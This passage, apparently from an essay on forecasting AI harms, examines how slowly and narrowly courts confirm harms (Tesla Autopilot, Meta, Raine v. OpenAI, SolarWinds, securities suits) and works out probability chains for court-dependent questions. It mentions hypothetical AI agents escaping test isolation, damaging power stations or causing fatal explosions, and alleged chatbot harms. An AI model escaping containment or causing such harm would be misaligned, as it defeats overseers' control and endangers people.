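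This ruling came almost four years after the first crash, and a forecaster watching only for verdicts would have missed it. A question that required a conviction would still have resolved No, because O'Connor dismissed the charge in November 2025 at the government's request.

### Benavides v. Tesla

Tesla's Autopilot is the closest of these products to the AI systems that forecasters worry about, though it only assists a human driver. On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S with Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside the SUV, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

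Benavides's family sued Tesla in 2021, and Angulo followed in 2022. They argued that the car should have refused to run Autopilot on that kind of road, used a camera to check that McGee was watching, and braked for obstacles outside its lane. They also said Tesla had failed to warn drivers. Tesla (2025) answered that McGee had kept his foot on the accelerator, overriding the car's cruise control, and that no car in 2019 could have prevented the crash.

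Tesla's advertising became evidence about what drivers would expect. In a 2016 video, Tesla told viewers that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons", according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. Juries could therefore reach different verdicts on two equally dangerous systems if one company had advertised more honestly.

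On August 1, 2025, more than six years after the crash, a federal jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. Reuters (2025) reports that the jury put the victims' losses at $129 million, of which Tesla owes its 33% share, about $42.6 million. McGee had already settled and won't pay the rest. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla, bringing Tesla's total to the $243 million reported in headlines. The best measure of harm here is the $129 million in losses.

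The 33% measures blame rather than causation, since the crash might not have happened without both a distracted driver and a badly designed car. Even so, Benavides's death would probably not meet Manifold's requirement that an AI system be the primary cause.

The outcome also depended partly on the victims being bystanders. In most fatal Autopilot crashes, the driver dies (Marquette University Law School, *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla*, 2025). In most states, a driver who was 67% at fault would get nothing, so Tesla would win even if a jury found the same defect and divided the blame in the same way.

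Tesla turned down a $60 million settlement offer before the trial, according to Electrek (2026). In February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, and the company appealed. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the appeal as pending. Tesla argues, among other things, that Florida law limits punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages. If the appeals court agrees, the total will fall to about $170 million, but that will not change the fact that Benavides died and Angulo was badly injured.

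A case like this is unlikely to establish how many people Autopilot has killed, because the rules of evidence limit what the jury can hear about other accidents. According to the defence law firm WSHB, the judge excluded a long list of other Tesla accidents as unfairly prejudicial and admitted only a few similar ones. Tesla argues that even those should have been excluded, and has asked for a new trial partly on that basis. Federal safety regulators, who have no such restriction, reported in 2024 that they had identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse of Autopilot seemed to have played a part.

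The trial exposed evidence that outsiders wouldn't otherwise have seen. It also revealed a dispute over data from the crashed car, some of which the plaintiffs suggested Tesla had deleted. Tesla says the judge rejected the accusation that it withheld or destroyed evidence in bad faith.

One verdict also provides little evidence about other Autopilot crashes. A California jury had cleared Tesla in October 2023 over a different death. In September 2026 Tesla settled another fatal case, according to Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death* (2026), so no jury will decide what caused that crash.

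### K.G.M. v. Meta and YouTube

*Addictive software litigation*, by Grossman and Ramberg, recounts the case of K.G.M., who started using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 9 and blamed features such as infinite scrolling for her compulsive use, depression and suicidal thoughts. She sued in 2023. TikTok and Snap settled before the trial, and on March 25, 2026, the jury found against Meta and YouTube. The $6 million award included $3 million in punitive damages, with $2.1 million against Meta and $900,000 against YouTube, according to Law360's *Jury Returns Verdict Of $6M In 'Addiction' Trial Against Meta, YouTube* (2026).

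The jury found that each company's conduct was a substantial factor in harming her, but it did not find that either app was a defective product. Judge Carolyn Kuhl had rejected the strict product-liability claims in 2023, leaving negligence, and the verdict form reflects this. California's standard form for such cases, Justia's *CACI No. VF-1205. Products Liability*, refers to what a reasonable manufacturer, distributor or seller would have done about a "product", while the Los Angeles Superior Court's form refers to a "platform designer or operator". A forecasting question on whether a court will find a social media algorithm "defective" should therefore not resolve Yes on this verdict, even though many people would describe the verdict that way.

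In July YouTube joined Meta in appealing the jury verdict (ABC News, *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*, 2026). Goldman told the Daily Journal that he wouldn't give much weight to any bellwether until appeals courts rule on the companies' free-speech and Section 230 defences.

The second Los Angeles bellwether case never reached a jury. The plaintiff, a Florida minor known as R.K.C., settled with Google, TikTok and Snap, then dropped his case against Meta in July without receiving anything from it. Meta said he had averaged 8.5 minutes a day on Instagram and had opened his account about six months before suing. If that is right, he would have struggled to prove that Instagram caused his problems. But neither the settlements nor the withdrawal is a finding on whether the companies harmed him.

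Jury selection for the next trial, against Meta and Snap, began in late October, according to CBS News' *Jury selection begins in Meta and Snap trial over social media addiction*. The Los Angeles court had 1,168 such cases pending the day after K.G.M.'s verdict, so at this rate juries will decide very few of them.

In the federal cases, about 1,200 school districts are suing social media companies over the costs of a mental health crisis among students. The first bellwether case, brought by Breathitt County in Kentucky, was due for trial in June 2026, but the last defendant settled in May, as Insurance Journal's *Meta Settles First Case Over School Costs Tied to Youth Mental Health* (2026) reports. The companies paid $27 million in total, according to Bloomberg's *Social Media Giants to Pay $27 Million in School Suit Accord* (2026). That payment reflects what they would spend to avoid one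 risky trial, and no court has found that they caused Breathitt any financial loss. Multiplying it by 1,200 therefore gives a meaningless figure of more than $32 billion, even though that amount would easily pass the thresholds in the frontier AI laws.

A larger trial, in which a group of states is suing Meta, opened in Oakland in August. Kentucky alone is asking for $40 billion, but this is in civil penalties, which depend on the number of violations, like New Mexico's $375 million.

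### Raine v. OpenAI and other chatbot cases

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. They claim that ChatGPT was defectively designed and that OpenAI was negligent and failed to warn users. They say the chatbot encouraged their son's suicidal thinking over several months. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death and says the chatbot urged him to seek help more than 100 times.

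The Raines' lawsuit is now 15 months old, and K.G.M.'s took well over two years to reach a verdict. The best-known earlier case, Garcia v. Character Technologies, settled. Moen searched for liability rulings in similar cases up to late October 2026 and found none.

New cases keep arriving, and they involve quite different chains of events:

- In *Multiple Tech Justice Law Lawsuits Accuse OpenAI of Negligence*, Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits in October, including one over the death of a 15-year-old.
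- A woman with epilepsy died after ChatGPT allegedly planned how she should reduce the medication that controlled her seizures, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*.
- A woman is suing over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the case because it couldn't have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone, Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports.

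A verdict in one of these cases would provide little evidence about the others. A jury could find that the medication plan killed the woman with epilepsy without deciding whether a chatbot can drive a healthy teenager to suicide. If the judge accepts OpenAI's argument about the shooting, the case will end with no finding on what effect ChatGPT had on the gunman.

Plaintiffs must also identify what was wrong with the design. In the social media cases they could point to infinite scrolling. For a chatbot, the defect may be a missing feature. Stanford Law School argues this about an insurer's lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT practised law without a licence, where the proposed defect is that the model had no mechanism for refusing. A jury that accepted such an argument would be endorsing a particular safeguard. That would be useful for other developers to know, but it wouldn't show how often people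 are harmed when the safeguard is missing.

Chatbot cases have one advantage over drug cases. The conversations can survive word for word, with the time of each message, so jurors can read them and judge how the user responded. In the Vioxx case, nobody could see what the drug was doing inside Robert Ernst's arteries.

ChatGPT's total effect on suicides is much harder to establish than its role in a single death. OpenAI said in October 2025 that 800 million people used ChatGPT each week. About 9 in every 100,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year, so at that rate a group that size would have roughly 72,000 suicides a year even if ChatGPT had no effect. If ChatGPT increased the rate by 5%, it would cause 3,600 extra deaths a year, and almost none of the families could prove that it caused their relative's death. Individual families could still have good cases even if ChatGPT prevented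 more suicides than it caused.

### Whether any court confirmed the total

| Case | Harm | Complaint | First finding | Position on December 5, 2026 | Did a court confirm the total harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vioxx (Ernst v. Merck) | Drug on sale 1999–2004; Robert Ernst died in 2001 | 2002 | August 2005, jury verdict | Verdict reversed in 2008; Merck settled most other cases for $4.85 billion | No |
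| Boeing 737 MAX | October 2018 and March 2019 | From November 2018 | October 2022, ruling on victims' rights | Nearly all civil cases settled; criminal charge dismissed in 2025 | Yes, 346 deaths, already known |
| Benavides v. Tesla | April 2019 | 2021 | August 2025, jury verdict | Tesla has appealed | Only for one crash |
| K.G.M. v. Meta and YouTube | From childhood | 2023 | March 2026, jury verdict | Both companies have appealed | Only for one person |
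| Raine v. OpenAI | April 2025 | August 2025 | None | Pending | No |

The only court that confirmed a total did so for two plane crashes, where the number of deaths was already known and the judge had to decide only the cause. Vioxx probably hurt hundreds of times as many people, but it did so by making a common illness more common, and no court came close to counting them. If an AI agent caused an explosion that killed 70 people, a court might well confirm it eventually, but courts could hear cases for 20 years without establishing that chatbots had slightly raised the suicide rate in every country, even if they had.

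In the three cases where a jury had to decide whether the company was liable, each verdict came more than four years after the harm began. An appeals court has reversed one verdict, and the other two are under appeal. Someone who resolved a forecasting question on the day of each verdict would already have been wrong once, at least about what the evidence could prove.

These five cases are a biased sample because they are famous. People remember lawsuits that led to a dramatic trial or followed a disaster, and they rarely hear about the ones that a judge dismissed or the parties settled quietly. Harms that nobody sued over don't appear at all. Courts therefore probably confirm a smaller share of ordinary product injuries than the table suggests. They may confirm those injuries faster, though, since companies fight hardest when thousands of other claims depend on the result.

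## What securities litigation shows

After a disaster involving a publicly traded company, the company's investors often sue, sometimes within weeks, in addition to the people who were injured. The investors allege that the company misled them about a risk and that the share price fell when the truth came out. Because these suits start early and involve large sums, a forecaster could easily mistake one for the first official confirmation of an AI disaster.

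### What investors have to prove

Most investor suits are class actions under Section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, which bans fraud in the buying and selling of securities. The investors mainly have to prove four things:

- False statement: the company said something untrue or misleading that a reasonable investor would have considered important.
- Intent or recklessness, which lawyers call scienter: an honest mistake isn't enough.
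- Reliance: the investors bought because of the statement. Few of them read company filings, so courts usually presume that people who buy in an efficient market rely on the price, which reflects what the company has said.
- Loss causation: the false statement caused the investors' loss. In 2005 the US Supreme Court held that it isn't enough to have paid too much. Investors must connect the later fall in the price to the false statement.

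The SEC has less to prove than private investors do when it sues, because it doesn't have to show that anyone relied on a false statement or lost money. It must show that the statement was material, made with scienter, and connected with a securities trade, as McDermott's *SEC Faces Headwinds in SolarWinds Cybersecurity Litigation* explains.

A court can decide a securities fraud case without deciding how much harm the public suffered. Suppose an AI agent causes an explosion that kills 70 people, and shares in its developer fall 20%. If the developer had told investors that its agents couldn't operate industrial equipment without human approval, and its managers knew this was false, the investors might well win. The jury would have to decide what the managers knew and how much the false assurance had inflated the share price, but not how many people died.

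If the developer had instead warned investors that its agents might cause fatal accidents, the investors would probably lose their suit. Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs* reports that the document Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public contains more than 90 pages of risk disclosures, including "existential risks to humanity". Investors who lost money in an AI catastrophe would struggle to argue that Anthropic had hidden the risk. A count of successful investor suits would therefore tend to miss disasters at companies that had disclosed the danger.

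A warning can be misleading if it presents something that has already happened as a mere possibility. Cornerstone Research's *Securities Class Action Filings* (2026) describes a May 2026 appeal ruling that such warnings aren't automatically misleading. The case was about demand for Gap's plus-size clothes. The court reasoned that every clothing retailer sometimes misjudges the market, and it contrasted such risks with more discrete events. An AI developer that warned that its agents "may" escape from a test, when they already had, would probably be in a weaker position than Gap. To rule for the investors on that basis, the court would have to find that the escape had happened. That finding is about as close as a securities case is likely to come to confirming an AI incident.

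### How investor suits end

Two consultancies publish the main statistics: Cornerstone Research, which works with Stanford Law School, and NERA, which has its own database. Cornerstone's *Securities Class Action Filings* and NERA's annual report, *Recent Trends in Securities Class Action Litigation* (Flores, Starykh and Velikova), both cover 2025. A second NERA report with the same title (2026) covers the first half of 2026. Cornerstone's settlement figures and NERA's durations come from Cornerstone's *Record High Median Securities Class Action Settlement Amount* and Cooley's *Securities Class Action Trends in 2025* (2026) and *Securities Class Action Trends* (2026).

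| | Cornerstone Research, 2025 | Flores and colleagues, 2025 | Cornerstone Research, first half of 2026 | NERA, first half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New suits | 207 | 207 | 121 | 118 |
| AI-related suits | 16 | 17 | 15 | 18 |
| Dismissals | No figure | 155 | No figure | 65 |
| Settlements | 74 | 79 | 39 | 40 |
| Median time from filing to settlement | 3.5 years | 3.3 years | No figure | 3.7 years |
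| Median time from filing to dismissal | No figure | 1.6 years | No figure | 1.5 years |
| Jury verdicts | 0 | No figure | 3 | No figure |

Investor suits almost never reach trial. Of the main types of federal suit filed between 1997 and 2025, 46% settled, 45% were dismissed and only 22 (0.4%) reached trial. The three verdicts in early 2026 were unusual, since no year since 2009 had had more than one trial, and all three cases had taken years. In March, a jury found Elon Musk liable for misleading investors about fake accounts on Twitter, in a case from 2022. Juries cleared the defendants in the other two cases, which dated from 2020 and 2016.

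Dismissed securities suits often produce no new evidence. Federal law normally pauses discovery until the judge has ruled on the motion to dismiss, so investors usually never see the company's internal documents if the judge grants it. Cooley reports that judges granted 62% of the motions to dismiss they decided in suits filed and resolved between 2016 and 2025.

Judges may be dismissing AI-related suits more often than they used to. By the end of 2025, they had dismissed 38% of those filed in 2021 and 33% of those filed in 2022, well below the rates for other suits. For suits filed in 2023, they had dismissed 57% of the AI-related ones and 46% of the others. Cooley thinks this is probably because judges have become more familiar with the subject. But only seven AI-related suits were filed in 2023, and if judges had dismissed three instead of four, the rate would have been 43%, below that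 of other suits.

The number of suits isn't a good measure of the number of incidents either. Cornerstone Research recorded no cybersecurity-related suits in the first half of 2026, for the first time since 2016, though hackers were surely still breaking into companies.

### SolarWinds

The 2020 attack on SolarWinds closely parallels a security incident at an AI developer, because a flaw at one software company exposed thousands of its customers. SolarWinds makes Orion, a program that government agencies and large companies use to monitor their computer networks. Russian hackers hid malicious code in Orion's updates, which customers then installed. Bloomberg Law's *SolarWinds' $26 Million Deal in Russian-Hack Suit Gets Final Nod* (2023) cites a White House count of nine federal agencies and around 100 businesses that suffered secondary attacks.

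The SolarWinds breach became public in December 2020, and investors sued in January 2021. They alleged that the company had described security measures it didn't have. In March 2022 the judge let most of the case go ahead but dismissed the main fraud claim against the former chief executive, because the investors hadn't adequately alleged that he acted with scienter (intent to deceive or severe recklessness). SolarWinds then handed over more than 125,000 documents.

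The two sides agreed to settle for $26 million in October 2022, and the judge gave final approval in July 2023. The *Notice of (I) Pendency of Class Action and Proposed Settlement*, from the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas, estimated that investors would receive about 62 cents a share before legal fees. It also stated that it was not an expression of the court's opinion on the merits and that the settlement was not an admission of wrongdoing.

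The dispute over loss causation would have interested forecasters most. The defendants argued that a sophisticated crime had caused the investors' losses, and that the hackers would have defeated even the best security. If a jury had agreed, the investors might have received nothing. To rule for the investors, the jury might have had to decide whether poor security had let the hackers in. A forecaster trying to assign responsibility for a similar attack through an AI product would want that finding, but the parties settled before a jury considered the question.

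The SEC sued SolarWinds and its security chief, Timothy Brown, in October 2023. In July 2024 Judge Paul Engelmayer dismissed most of the case, including the claims that the company's securities filings were false, according to *Court Dismisses Most of SEC's Claims Against SolarWinds* (Prager and Sarlitto, 2024). He let the SEC continue only with its claims about the "Security Statement" on the company's website, which described practices such as its password rules. The SEC could have won on those claims even if no one had hacked SolarWinds.

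In July 2025 the parties told the court they had agreed in principle to settle. But on November 20 the SEC dropped the case permanently. McGuireWoods' *SEC Voluntarily Dismisses Landmark Enforcement Action Against SolarWinds and Its CISO* (2025) notes that the agreement to dismiss doesn't address what had changed. The SEC's *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025) gives only "the exercise of its discretion" as the reason.

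Almost five years after the breach became public, neither case had produced a finding about how much damage the hackers did. The White House published its count of victims within about two months. A forecasting question based on government statements could have resolved in early 2021, while one based on these two cases would have resolved No.

The $26 million is also a poor measure of the damage. In 2024 Alphabet agreed to pay investors $350 million, more than 13 times as much, over a flaw in its Google+ social network that exposed users' private data. Google said it had found no evidence that anyone misused the data.

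### Exaggerated claims about AI

According to Insurance Journal (2025), much of the recent growth in AI-related suits comes from AI washing, in which companies "exaggerate, misrepresent, or falsify" their AI capabilities. These suits usually allege that the AI could do less than the company said or didn't exist, so counting them as evidence of harm from AI would produce false positives.

The SEC has brought several cases over misleading claims about AI. In 2024 the investment adviser Delphia paid a $225,000 penalty for claiming that it used AI to analyse its clients' data when it didn't. In 2025 the agency found that Presto Automation had misled investors about its drive-through ordering system, which still needed human help with most orders. That April, federal prosecutors charged the founder of the shopping app Nate with fraud. They alleged that he had raised more than $40 million by claiming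 that the app's AI made purchases automatically, when workers in the Philippines made them by hand.

Investor suits can involve far larger sums. In June 2025 shareholders sued Apple, alleging that it had misled them about how soon it could add advanced AI features to its assistant, Siri. Apple's market value had fallen by about $900 billion from its peak. Even if the shareholders won, the court would have found only that Apple misled them about a delay in its AI features. But a carelessly worded forecasting question about whether "a court will find that a company's AI caused losses of more than $1 billion" might resolve Yes.

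The verdict against Musk could cause similar confusion, because he runs a company that develops AI and the jury found that he had misled investors about "bots". The bots were fake Twitter accounts, and the case did not concern anything his AI models had done.

Exaggerated claims about safety are more relevant to forecasters than exaggerated claims about ability. If a developer told investors that it tested its models in secure isolation when it knew that they had escaped, a suit could reveal what the company knew. But these suits can fail even if the product is dangerous. In 2024 a federal judge dismissed a suit by Tesla shareholders who accused the company of overstating the safety and abilities of Autopilot. Less than a year later, the jury in Benavides found that Autopilot's design had contributed to a fatal crash. The two decisions are consistent because the shareholders, unlike the victims'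 families, had to show that Tesla knowingly made false statements.

### AI developers with publicly traded shares

For years, the main AI developers with publicly traded shares were large technology companies such as Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft. SpaceX, which owns Musk's AI company xAI, went public in June 2026 and raised $75 billion, and Anthropic followed in November and raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). OpenAI still appears to be private, so its attack on Hugging Face caused no drop in share price that investors could sue over.

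No investor suit against Anthropic seems to have become public yet, which isn't surprising less than three weeks after its initial public offering. When investors sue over an offering, the median delay is 306 days, according to Cornerstone Research. A delay of that length would put a suit against Anthropic in September 2027. The figure covers only companies that investors did sue, so it doesn't mean that a suit is likely.

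Investors who sue over a public offering often use a different law, Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933. It covers false statements in the registration statement, which a company files before selling its shares. Investors don't have to prove scienter or loss causation, although the company can reduce damages by proving the price fell for another reason. Section 11 suits are therefore easier to win, but a win is even weaker evidence that an AI model did anything harmful.

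The offering price also limits the damages. Suppose a developer sells shares at $100, they rise to $200, and a disaster then cuts the price to $120. People who bought in the offering would still have a profit, so they would have no damages to claim under Section 11, even if the disaster killed many people.

Some future investor disputes may never reach a court. In September 2025 the SEC announced that it would no longer treat mandatory arbitration as an obstacle to a public offering. If state corporate law allows it, a developer could require its shareholders to arbitrate their claims, and the findings might stay confidential.

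### The share price as a fast signal

Courts may take years to rule on an investor suit, but the share price moves within minutes of the news. Economists use a method called an event study to estimate how much of the movement the news caused. They use past prices to work out how the shares normally move with the market, and then calculate

abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

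Here β is how strongly the shares respond to the market, and α is their average daily return when the market doesn't move.

Suppose a developer worth $500 billion discloses that its agents have damaged several power stations. Its shares fall 9% that day, while the market falls 2%. If β is 1.5 and α is zero, the market's decline explains a fall of 3%. The abnormal return is therefore −6%, a loss of $30 billion in market value. If abnormal returns for these shares usually have a standard deviation of 2%, a fall this large is unlikely to be chance. The estimate is imprecise, though, with a 95% confidence interval of about $10 billion to $50 billion.

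An analyst could measure an abnormal fall in a company's share price the same evening. SolarWinds shares fell about 25% in the two days after the company disclosed the hack, long before anyone knew how many customers the hackers had attacked. Forecasters can therefore treat a sudden abnormal fall as a sign that something serious may have happened and a reason to investigate.

However, share prices react to a harm only when it becomes news. SolarWinds had been distributing the infected updates since about March 2020, but its shares showed no sign of it for nine months. Other news on the same day, such as disappointing sales, can also distort the result. Newly listed companies are harder to study because they have few past prices. By December 4, Anthropic's shares had traded on only 11 days, whereas event studies often use several months of data or more. After a large enough catastrophe, there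 might be no prices at all, as when US stock exchanges closed for four trading days after the September 11 attacks.

Investors may also have expected the event. If they thought there was a 40% chance of an accident that would cost the developer $50 billion, the company's market value would already have been about $20 billion lower. The accident would then reduce it by only another $30 billion.

Courts scrutinize such estimates. Investors sued Boeing over its statements about safety after a panel blew off a 737 MAX in flight in January 2024. Cornerstone Research reports that in July 2026 an appeals court ruled that the investors couldn't yet proceed as a class, because their expert hadn't explained how he would calculate how much the alleged misstatements had inflated Boeing's share price on any given day. Both sides agreed that the panel had come off, but two and a half years later they were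 still arguing about how to measure the investors' loss.

Even a perfect event study would measure only the change in the profits that investors expect from a company, which is the wrong measure for most questions about AI disasters. A share price falls when investors expect fines, lost customers or stricter regulation, but it doesn't reflect damage that the company will never have to pay for. If the damaged power stations caused blackouts that cost hospitals and factories $40 billion, but investors expected the developer to pay only $2 billion in compensation, the other $38 billion wouldn't directly affect its share price.

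Market value can also fall sharply when nobody has been hurt, which is a good reason for the frontier AI laws to exclude such losses. Cornerstone Research calculates that companies facing new AI-related suits in the first half of 2026 lost $385 billion in market value around the days when the alleged truth came out. That is 385 times the damage threshold in those laws, but Cornerstone warns against treating such figures as a measure of liability or damages, because they include the effects of unrelated news.

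Some of what investors lose is somebody else's gain. If a false statement inflates a share price by $10, a person who buys at that price loses $10 when the truth comes out, but the shareholder who sold to them received an extra $10. The buyer may deserve compensation, but the two of them together are no poorer. A fire that destroys a power station is different, because nobody else gains what the owner loses.

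## How to write and price a question that depends on a court

For the sample question on critical harm to resolve Yes, an AI model has to cause such a harm, somebody has to sue, and the case has to last long enough to produce the right finding before the deadline. The probability of Yes is therefore a product:

P(Yes) = P(harm) × P(suit) × P(survives dismissal) × P(no settlement first) × P(finding meets the threshold) × P(in time)

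Each factor is the probability of an event, given that everything to its left has already happened. For example, P(survives dismissal) is the chance that a judge lets the case go ahead, given that there was a harm and somebody sued over it.

### Putting numbers in the chain

The numbers below are illustrative, and only the last is calculated. It is the share of harms that courts confirm before a five-year question closes if the average lag is five years.

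| Link | Probability | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A critical harm occurs | 0.10 | |
| Somebody sues | 0.95 | Nobody can identify the developer, or it is out of reach |
| The suit survives dismissal | 0.70 | The judge decides that the law recognises no such claim |
| No settlement comes first | 0.15 | The developer pays to end the case |
| The finding meets the threshold | 0.60 | The developer wins, or the court rules on only one victim |
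| The finding comes in time | 0.37 | The trial is still two years away |

The product is 0.0022, or about 0.2%, so a forecaster who believes there is a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe should put the chance of Yes at about 0.2%. Someone who reads that forecast without the rules is likely to think the forecaster is hardly worried.

The answer No is almost worthless as evidence. If courts never wrongly find a harm, Bayes' rule gives

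P(harm | No) = P(harm) × P(No | harm) / P(No) = 0.10 × 0.978 / 0.998 ≈ 0.098

After waiting five years, the forecaster should lower their probability that a catastrophe occurred from 10% to 9.8%. They would have learned far more about whether one occurred by reading the newspapers.

True Yes resolutions are so rare that even a few false ones would make a Yes much weaker evidence of a critical harm. If the question wrongly resolved Yes in one of every 500 five-year periods without a critical harm, because of a default judgment or a careless reading of the rules, a Yes would raise the probability of such a harm to only 55%.

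Scores can't separate good forecasters from bad ones on a question like this either. If one person puts the chance of a harm at 1% and another at 30%, and both work through the chain correctly, they will forecast 0.02% and 0.7%. The Brier score, a common way to score forecasts, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, so lower is better. If the question resolves No, their scores will differ by less than 0.0001. On a question about the harm itself, their scores would differ by about 0.09 if no harm occurred and 0.49 if one did.

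A market's minimum price step can also be too large for such an unlikely outcome. Kalshi's *CASEWIN*, the exchange's template for contracts on court cases, sets a minimum step of one cent on a contract that pays a dollar. A contract on the sample question would be worth a fifth of a cent, and wouldn't be worth a full cent until the chance of a harm reached 45%. The price would therefore be much the same whether or not traders expected a catastrophe.

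### How much the settlement and time links matter

Settlement is the weakest link, and the deadline comes next. The table changes those two numbers and leaves the others alone.

| P(no settlement first) | P(in time) | P(Yes) | Belief in the harm after a No |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.07% | 9.9% |
| 0.15 | 0.37 | 0.2% | 9.8% |
| 0.15 | 0.91 | 0.5% | 9.5% |
| 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.7% | 9.3% |
| 0.50 | 0.91 | 1.8% | 8.3% |
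| 1.00 | 1.00 | 4.0% | 6.3% |

Even if nobody settled and courts were never late, a No would reduce concern that the harm occurred by less than half, because suits would still fail for legal reasons or produce findings too narrow for a Yes.

Multiplying the probabilities of the links is exact only if each one is conditional on the earlier links. In practice people take a dismissal rate from one set of cases and a settlement rate from another, and the links aren't independent. Clear evidence helps a suit survive dismissal and makes a broad finding more likely, but it also encourages the developer to settle. Suppose half of all disasters have an obvious cause, with probabilities of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.9 for surviving dismissal, avoiding settlement and meeting the threshold. The other half have an unclear cause, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. The averages are the 0.70, 0.15 and 0.60 used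 above, and their product is 6.3%. Multiplying within each half and then averaging the results gives the correct figure, 5.6%. The difference is small compared with the uncertainty about settlement alone.

The number of lawsuits matters more. The chain treats a disaster as leading to one suit, but 70 deaths could lead to dozens. If five suits each had a 15% chance of avoiding settlement and the outcomes were independent, the chance that at least one avoided it would be 56%. The outcomes wouldn't be independent, though, because defendants can settle several suits together, as Character Technologies and Google did with five families. And if only one family refused to settle, the court might make a finding about only one death, so a higher probability that some suit avoids settlement would come with a lower probability that the finding meets the question's threshold.

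The longer a case takes, the more chances the parties have to settle. If a disaster bankrupts the developer, the bankruptcy can stop every case against it for years.

### Which legal event should count

A question writer can avoid the later links in the chain by having the question resolve Yes on an earlier event. The percentages below use the same illustrative chain and assume average lags of six months for a complaint, 18 months for a refusal to dismiss, five years for a verdict and six and a half years for the end of an appeal. They also assume that 18% of findings don't survive appeal.

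| Trigger | Critical harms caught within five years | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody files a complaint | 86% | Very common, since anyone can allege anything |
| A judge refuses to dismiss it | 47% | Common, since the judge assumes the allegations are true |
| A verdict or ruling finds a harm above the threshold | 2% | Uncommon |
| That finding survives all appeals | 1.5% | Rare |

By August 2026, OpenAI alone faced a dozen suits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to wrongful death, mental distress and a public nuisance, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026). Someone could easily file a complaint blaming an AI model for more than 50 deaths even if no model had caused that many. If the chance of such a complaint over five years were 50% without the harm, seeing one would raise the probability that the harm had occurred from 10% to only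 16%.

The absence of a complaint is much better evidence that no harm occurred than the absence of a verdict, because people injured in a disaster nearly always sue, and do so quickly. With the same numbers, five years without a complaint would lower the probability of harm from 10% to about 3%, while five years without a verdict would lower it only to 9.8%. Complaints are therefore useful for ruling out a harm and verdicts for confirming one, but no single trigger does both well.

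A verdict shows that a harm occurred only if the jury ruled on that harm. Elon Musk's suit accusing OpenAI of abandoning its nonprofit mission survived a motion to dismiss and a motion for summary judgment, and jurors heard three weeks of testimony. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that they then took two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late. They therefore never ruled on whether OpenAI had done what he alleged. OpenAI's lawyer still said that the jury had found Musk's stories to be "stories, not facts", as quoted in Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission*. A resolver who relied on the lawyer's account would have recorded a finding the jury never made.

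The phrase "final judgment" is risky in a question, because a court may not enter one until it has dealt with every claim in the case. Francesca Gino, a former Harvard Business School professor accused of fabricating data, sued Harvard in August 2023. A federal judge ruled against her on all eight of her claims in November 2026. But Chavez and Devine Guzmán (2026), in *Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino Asks Court to Reconsider Ruling*, report that the court had still not entered a final judgment at the end of that month. Harvard's defamation claim against her was pending, and she had asked the judge to reconsider one of his eight rulings.

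### A market that mixed filing with outcome

Manifold's *Will an AI provider be sued due to the actions taken by their AI* is an attempt to use an early trigger without counting frivolous suits. Its headline is about being sued, but its rules also require the case to "come to either a settlement, trial, or other resolution indicating liability or non-liability", though they later allow a case that isn't fully resolved by the closing date, as long as somebody has determined that it has some merit.

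Those two rules conflict, because a pending case can count under one but not the other. The rules also don't specify who determines merit. Some readers would say a judge does so by refusing to dismiss the case. A settlement also counts under the rules, even if the claim was weak.

The meaning of "action" is also unclear. The market's example is GPT-4 injuring somebody with a robot arm, but a commenter proposed Walters v. OpenAI, a defamation case about a false statement, as grounds for resolving Yes.

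The market stood at 74% with weeks left before its deadline at the end of 2025. The ruling in Walters had come six months earlier, in the same month that a judge let Garcia v. Character Technologies go ahead. If traders had agreed on what the rules meant, the price should have been close to 0% or 100%. Most of the remaining uncertainty was probably about how the market's creator would read the rules, rather than what AI systems would do.

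One advantage of this design is that the question can resolve within a year or two, even if the parties settle. It would have worked reasonably well as a measure of how soon AI companies would face serious litigation. But nobody could use it to count harms, because a Yes can mean that the company lost, won or settled.

### A market that was void without a verdict

Manifold's *Will Harvard be found liable for damages to Gino* has nothing to do with AI, but it deals with settlement in a way that AI question writers might want to copy. It would resolve Yes if a trial verdict held Harvard liable and No if a verdict cleared it. If Harvard settled, or if there was no verdict before 2026, the market would be void and traders would get their money back. (The text twice calls Harvard a plaintiff. It was a defendant.)

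In June 2025 the price was 20%. Because of the voiding rule, this was an estimate of the chance that Harvard would lose *if* the case reached a verdict. The rule helped because traders could estimate that chance without also having to guess whether the case would settle.

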